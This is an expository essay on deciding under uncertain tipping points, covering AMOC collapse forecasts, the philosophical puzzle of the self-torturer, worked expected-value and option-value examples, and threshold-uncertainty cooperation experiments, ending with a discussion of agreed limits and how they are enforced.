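Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in 2024 and concluded that the uncertainties were too large to predict when tipping would occur. The estimated date depends on the assumed type of tipping point, the part of the ocean used to represent the whole circulation, and how researchers fill gaps in the early records. Different reasonable choices gave dates from 2050 to 8065. The earlier study's 95 percent range therefore holds only if its assumptions are right.

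Newer work has not settled the dispute. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) argues that the circulation is getting closer to tipping, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about where the threshold is and how likely a collapse is before 2100. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) tested the standard indicators on a computer model, using 50,000 simulated records in which the circulation collapsed. The indicators could not predict a collapse 200 years ahead. Collapsing and surviving circulations remained statistically indistinguishable until shortly before the collapse. The simulations combined slow pressure, fast change and random shocks, as the real ocean may.

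*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) reports low confidence in the timing of any collapse. Researchers produced it with the help of AI, so its claims are worth checking against the original studies. It cites a model by Kim and colleagues in which up to 1,300 years can pass between the tipping point and the collapse. If the real ocean behaved like this, a warning could be right about the tipping point even if the collapse did not come for a thousand years. People might dismiss the warning as a false alarm while they still had time to act on it.

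### Why a warning of collapse says little about permanence

Critical slowing down, when it is real, means that a system's present state is becoming less stable. That isn't necessarily bad. In the model that Scheffer and colleagues use for Pueblo societies, people's support for the existing order weakens, so a tyranny close to being overthrown could show the same signs as a democracy close to failure.

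The same signs can also appear before a recovery. In the grazing model, bare land also has a tipping point, at G = 1, below which it turns green again. As herders reduce their flocks towards that level, the bare land takes longer to return to its usual state after an unusually wet or dry year. An observer who assumed that this slowing always meant trouble would mistake a coming recovery for a decline.

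To predict that a society will collapse, we need evidence that it is fragile, and we need to know how often societies with the same signs survive and how long the others take to fall. The Neolithic and Pueblo studies can't provide those figures because they contain no comparable sample of societies that lasted, and world civilization is a single case that hasn't collapsed.

Predicting whether a collapse will be permanent is even harder. The collapses with clear warnings in these studies were setbacks or transformations, and there is no example of a permanent global collapse on which to test a warning sign.

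More data of the same kind would not solve this problem. Suppose two groups of herders live on identical land and slowly increase grazing from 3 to just above 5. After the land has turned bare, the first group can remove all its animals and live on fish until the grass returns. The second has no other food and can't reduce grazing below 3, so its loss is permanent. Up to the tipping point, the records of both pastures show the same slow recoveries and growing fluctuations. An observer would have to find out what else the herders can eat to tell in advance which loss would be permanent.

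## How to choose when the point cannot be located

People in a slow decline will usually have to act without knowing where the point of no return is. They may know only that each further step brings a small gain, and that too many steps will ruin them. Philosophers have studied this kind of choice through a puzzle about a man who earns money by hurting himself a little more each week.

### The self-torturer

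Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may leave the dial where it is or turn it up by one, and he gets $10,000 every time he turns it up. Before each choice he may try out the settings to learn how they feel, but once he chooses to turn the dial up, he can never turn it back down.

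He can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, so another $10,000 always seems worth taking. But if he keeps taking the money, he will end up with $10 million and in such agony that he would gladly give all the money back to return to setting 0. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000.

*Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Andreou, 2005) applies this to pollution and similar harms, which often build up from effects too small to matter individually. Andreou argues that such damage can happen even when nobody's interests conflict, although it is commonly explained by polluters keeping the benefits and sharing the harm with everyone else. Suppose a single village owns a lake and shares everything equally. Each extra bucket of waste saves the villagers some work and makes no noticeable difference to the water,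 so they could ruin the lake even though they all want the same thing. If she is right, ending the rivalry between countries would not be enough to prevent a slow decline.

### Where he should stop

Most philosophers agree that the self-torturer should take some of the money and stop before the pain gets too bad. They disagree about why it is rational to stop when the next step still looks worth taking.

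Quinn thinks the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. Suppose he plans to stop at setting 300. When he gets there he will prefer 301, but he knew that when he made the plan, so that preference gives him no reason to change his mind. According to *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White 2015), Quinn would let him revise the plan only if he learned something new.

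Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, object that this is too strict. If a woman plans to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26, she has more money and feels no worse, so it is hard to see what she did wrong. The philosopher Michael Bratman defends keeping to the plan because someone who abandons it once will probably continue to the last setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that a rational person can expect to stop in time, because she knows the last setting is unacceptable. That is a fair reply about one rational person, but it is less convincing about governments, because a government that breaks its own limit sets a precedent and can't control how its successors use it.

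White has a different objection to Quinn. A man who never made a plan and turns the dial all the way to 1,000 has clearly gone wrong, but he has not broken a plan. White suggests that he should follow a plan that would have been reasonable to make at the start, even if he never made one. This suits a slow decline, in which the people who reach a sensible stopping point may be the great-grandchildren of those who took the first step.

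Those great-grandchildren may not know they are partway through a series of steps. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets the earlier steps each time and has no reason to expect more. He seems rational every time he takes the money, but he still ends up in agony. A generation that regards the world it was born into as normal is in a similar position. Good records of past conditions may therefore do more to stop a slow decline than a better theory of choice.

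Tenenbaum and Raffman propose judging the whole series of choices rather than each one. They compare the self-torturer to someone writing a book. Reading one more newspaper article won't prevent her from finishing it, but if she always reads one more, she will never finish. Her pattern of choices is then irrational, although no single choice is. On their account, a project like this requires her to work enough over the whole period, and permits her to work at a particular moment even if she would rather do something else. The self-torturer must likewise stop at some acceptable setting, and he may choose which.

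This account describes the mistake well, but it never requires anyone to act today. A government could sincerely accept that it must reverse a decline in time, yet conclude every year that it can wait another year. The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) makes a more basic objection, which is that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague. If less pain is always better, the self-torturer has to weigh the small amount of pain added by each turn of the dial against the money, rather than try to stay below some vague limit.

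### Whether every step is worth taking

If each turn has a cost, the standard theory of rational choice may be able to solve the puzzle. On that theory, a rational person chooses whatever has the highest expected value by her own preferences, and those preferences can't run in a circle. Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, illustrates this with a simplified self-torturer. Each turn of the dial brings him money worth 5 units, while his pain grows by about a third:

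| Setting | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4 | 21 |
| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 15 | 75 | 73 | 2 |
| 16 | 80 | 97 | −17 |

The self-torturer should stop at 10, because the extra pain of the eleventh turn slightly outweighs the money it brings. Real people's preferences are less exact, so the best setting is a blurred zone rather than a single point. Elson argues that the claim "one more turn never makes him worse off" is like the claim that one grain never makes the difference between a heap and something smaller. It seems true of every turn, but it is false of at least one, and we can't identify which. The self-torturer should stop somewhere in the blurred zone, where no setting is clearly better than another.

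Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, likewise defends the standard theory by denying that every step is worth taking. Each $10,000 matters less to the man than the one before, because he is already richer, while the pain keeps adding up. At some setting, the next payment is no longer worth the added pain. Economists use the same reasoning to work out how much pollution to allow.

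The standard theory still has difficulties. Budolfson considers a man at the best setting who is offered one last turn. Accepting may seem reasonable, since he would gain $10,000 and hardly notice the loss. But if he always ranked noticeable gains above unnoticeable losses, he would go all the way to setting 1,000. Elson acknowledges that nobody has fully solved the original puzzle. If neighbouring settings really feel the same, it is hard to explain how he could ever be justified in refusing the money.

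That difficulty matters less for a slow decline, because the harm doesn't have to be felt at each step. Soil loss, for example, can be measured long before anyone goes hungry. (Farmers can also measure a trend over thirty years when they can't see a change over one.)

In practice, these theories differ less than they seem to. All of them allow someone to stop while the next step still looks attractive, and none picks out a single correct setting. Budolfson doubts that any of them would help much, because someone at setting 0 has never lived for years with the pain or the wealth and so can't know where the best range is. Budolfson advises him to continue until he can tell that he has passed the best setting, and then stop.

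This is good advice if going slightly too far does little harm. Budolfson compares it to a game in which a player wins $10,000 a day until the day count reaches a secret number between 1 and 1,000, then loses $100 for each day she stays in. She should keep playing until she starts to lose. But anyone who followed the same advice in a slow decline might find the point of no return only by crossing it.

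### When a small step is a bad bet

Suppose a society can take 100 more steps, and one of them, equally likely to be any of the 100, will cross an unseen threshold. Each step brings 1 unit of benefit, and crossing the threshold does 200 units of harm. Each step has a 1 percent chance of crossing it, so the expected harm per step is 2 units. On average, each step therefore leaves the society worse off by 1 unit, even though 99 of the 100 are harmless.

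Stopping is still worthwhile after many steps. If nobody can see whether the society has crossed the threshold, then after 80 steps there is an 80 percent chance that it already has. But the next step still has a 1 percent chance of crossing it, so taking that step still loses 1 on average. If people can see that they have not yet crossed, a long record of safety in this example is a reason to be more careful, because the threshold must be at one of the 20 remaining steps. The next step then has a 5 percent chance of crossing it and loses 9 on average.

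Some small steps are worth the risk, however. If crossing the threshold meant losing 50 units instead of 200, each step would gain half a unit on average. If people couldn't see whether they had crossed, and there was only a 25 percent chance that a threshold existed, each step would again gain half a unit, even with the original loss of 200. To rule out a step, we therefore need to have some idea of how likely disaster is and how bad it would be, and not only know that it is possible.

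Tenenbaum and Raffman think cases of risk create a further problem for the standard theory. On that theory, if each cigarette brings the same pleasure and the same small chance of cancer, a smoker with stable preferences should either smoke every cigarette or never start. They object that someone could reasonably smoke a few and then quit. The choice about the 100 steps is also all or nothing, but only because every step brings the same gain. If the first ten steps gained 3 each and the rest gained 1, the society should take ten and stop. Unequal gains are probably closer to real life, since people tend to use a resource first where it does the most good.

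A society that thinks it is too late may also ask whether it still has a reason to stop. Elson compares the self-torturer with a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones to guide him in the hills, before nightfall. In the morning the shepherd has no need to hurry. By late afternoon he no longer has time to finish, and since half a cairn is useless to him, he might as well enjoy the rest of the day. The self-torturer still has a reason to stop, because each extra turn makes his pain worse however far he has gone. A declining society is like the shepherd only if nothing short of full recovery has any value. Otherwise it still has a reason to stop, because stopping sooner can make its permanent state less bad, and its members can rarely be sure that it is too late.

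### The value of keeping options open

In the examples so far, people could only continue or stop, but often they can also wait and learn more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that this gives us an extra reason to be cautious about a step we can't undo. If we hold back now, we can use what we learn to decide whether to take the step later. Economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open "option value".

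For example, suppose that a step gains 10 but has a 10 percent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 50. Going ahead is worth 5 on average, so it looks like a good idea. But suppose we can pause and find out for certain whether the step is safe, and that the delay costs 4 if we then go ahead:

| Choice | If the step is safe (90%) | If it is not (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 10 | −40 | 5 |
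| Pause, then decide | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |

Pausing is slightly better, although it gives up 4 of the 10 units in the more likely case. If people could repair the damage afterwards with a loss of only 10 units, going ahead at once would be worth 9, and there would be no reason to pause.

The pause is worthwhile only if the investigation finds more than about 91 percent of the unsafe steps. If it found only half of them, the pause would be worth 3.2, which is less than going ahead at once. Warning signals for the collapse of societies are far less reliable than this, so a pause spent only watching for them may achieve little. A pause is more useful if people spend it on research that could settle the question, or on making the loss easier to repair.

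The strongest argument against pausing is that a pause can become permanent. People may lose the skills needed to continue, or officials whose jobs depend on the pause may find reasons to extend it. If there is a 10 percent chance that the pause never ends and the 10 units are lost, the value of pausing falls to about 4.9, and going ahead is better. If permanent stagnation is itself a loss of 50, even a 1 percent chance of it makes pausing the worse choice. Such a loss is a serious possibility on definitions like Bostrom's, which count a permanent failure to develop as an existential catastrophe.

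Option value therefore doesn't always favour doing less. In Jones's model of a shrinking population, a society that waits too long to raise its birth rate might no longer find growth worthwhile, because knowledge keeps growing relative to the number of people. A society that raised its birth rate could lower it again later. It is usually more helpful to ask which mistake later generations could still correct than which choice looks more cautious.

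### What groups do about an uncertain threshold

Even people who agree that a step is a bad bet may take it if most of the harm would fall on others. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how groups behave when they face a threshold. They report that the fear of crossing a known threshold can make cooperation almost certain, even if people are unsure how bad crossing it would be. Uncertainty about where the threshold is harms cooperation far more.

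Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, measured how much uncertainty it takes to make cooperation fail. They recruited 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and divided them into 50 groups of ten. The game worked as follows:

1. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each, and contribute them to the group.
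2. Every chip that anyone contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players.
3. The players proposed a target for the group and announced what they would each contribute. These pledges were not binding.
4. They then made their real contributions, and a computer drew the threshold at random from a range they had known from the start.
5. If the group had contributed too few chips, every player lost €15.

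The average threshold was always 150 chips, and only the width of the range changed:

| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. In the last three rows, one of the 30 groups had a 7 percent chance and the other 29 had none.

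The change is sudden because greater uncertainty reduces the expected benefit of each chip. If the threshold is somewhere in a range of 10 chips, one more chip within that range lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. That is worth €1.50 to each player, more than the €1 an expensive chip costs. If the range is 20 chips, the same chip lowers the risk by only 5 points, worth €0.75. Including the €0.05 that each chip pays, a player has a selfish reason to keep contributing only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips. Yet the group would gain from full cooperation in all five versions. Even with a range of 100, an expensive chip bought within that range costs one player €1 and brings the ten players a total of €2.

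Better science may therefore not change behaviour until it narrows the range enough. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 50 would not give a selfish player a reason to cooperate, while narrowing it from 20 to 10 would. Early warnings could help in principle, but Barrett and Dannenberg caution that they may narrow the range too little or come too late.

Players may also tolerate more uncertainty about the threshold when they have more to lose. If each player stood to lose €95 instead of €15, the theory predicts that cooperation could survive a range of 100 chips. Even an existential threat may not make countries cooperate, however, because most of the victims of a slow decline would live in the future, and a government that counts only losses to its present citizens may treat an enormous loss as modest.

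According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups cooperate more when they know that a threshold exists but not where it is than when there is only gradual damage. The results are less clear when people don't know the odds either, which is the usual situation in a slow decline. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some studies find worse results than with known odds, while others find no significant difference.

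These games are a simple model of politics. The players were equally rich, contributed only once, and could not punish anyone who broke a promise. Real governments can negotiate for decades and retaliate against each other, which could make cooperation easier, but they differ in wealth and in how much they stand to lose, which could make it harder. The experiments are good evidence that uncertainty can undermine voluntary promises, but they don't show how much uncertainty real governments could tolerate and still cooperate.

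### Limits agreed in advance

When nobody can locate a threshold, one response is to agree on a clear limit. In an article for The Conversation, Elson points out that people often choose round numbers for their goals, such as eight hours of sleep or 2°C of global warming, for reasons too vague to rule out slightly more or slightly less. He thinks we should keep to an agreed climate target even though many of the sacrifices it requires will individually seem to make no difference.

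An arbitrary limit can be useful because it lets people argue once about a whole series of steps, before anyone has come to depend on the later ones. Otherwise they would have to decide at every step whether to continue, and the next step would always look attractive.

The limit need not be entirely arbitrary either. Suppose again that each step gains 1 unit and crossing the threshold loses 200, but the first part of the series is known to be safe. Experts disagree about whether the danger begins after step 55 or step 65, and they think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from there to step 100. If we stop at 55 and the danger begins after 65, we give up 10 units. If we stop at 65 and the danger begins after 55, we lose a net 34 units or so on average. We should therefore stop at 55 unless we are fairly confident that the danger begins after 65. In general, the limit should be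 near the safe end of the disputed range when the loss is large and permanent.

#### Review and expiry

A limit fixed forever would be unwise, since people may learn that the danger begins sooner or later than they thought. But regular reviews can bring the original problem back, because a slightly higher limit will seem harmless each time. If reviewers raise the limit by 2 percent a year, it will double in 35 years without anyone having decided to double it. The United States Congress, for example, has raised or suspended its legal limit on federal debt dozens of times.

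Quinn's view of plans suggests changing the limit only in response to new information. People's wish to go further once they reach the limit doesn't count, because they could have predicted it. Reviewers could also compare each proposal with the original limit as well as the current one, so that small increases don't add up unnoticed. They should be as free to lower the limit as to raise it.

Expiry dates can keep a pause from becoming permanent. If nobody acts, the risky activity resumes when a ban expires and stops when a permit expires. An expiring permit therefore makes more sense if the main danger is an irreversible step, and an expiring ban if it is permanent stagnation. If both dangers are serious, a ban could last as long as the necessary research is likely to take, and extending it could require a new decision based on the findings.

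Expiry dates don't always work. Britain reintroduced income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure, and it still formally expires every year, but Parliament has always renewed it. A ban could also expire before anyone has learned whether the banned step is safe.

#### Who sets the limit and who enforces it

Scientists may be able to estimate where a dangerous range begins, but they can't measure how much risk is acceptable or what counts as a loss. People who profit from further steps will usually want a later limit, and future generations, who would bear most of the harm, have no vote. Leaving the decision to a small group of experts would avoid some of this pressure, but Cremer and Kemp object that one group's values should not determine what counts as a disaster for everyone. A limit that most people regard as imposed on them is also unlikely to last.

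Setting a limit does little good if nobody enforces it. The students in the experiments could agree on a sensible target, but when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, most of them broke their pledges. A fine of slightly more than €1 for each missing chip would have made it cheaper to keep a pledge than to break it, however uncertain the threshold was. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement of this general kind. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which uses trade restrictions to deter countries from staying out or breaking its rules.

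Trade restrictions work best when a country would lose more from reduced trade than it would gain from breaking the limit. They may fail against a country that expects breaking it to bring a decisive military or economic advantage. Only a much stronger authority could hold such a country to the limit, perhaps one like the single world authority Bostrom proposes to restrain competition. But Caplan fears an authority that no country could resist most of all, because it might become a permanent tyranny. A coalition of independent states would enforce the limit less reliably, but its members could still leave if the limit proved mistaken or the coalition began to abuse its power.
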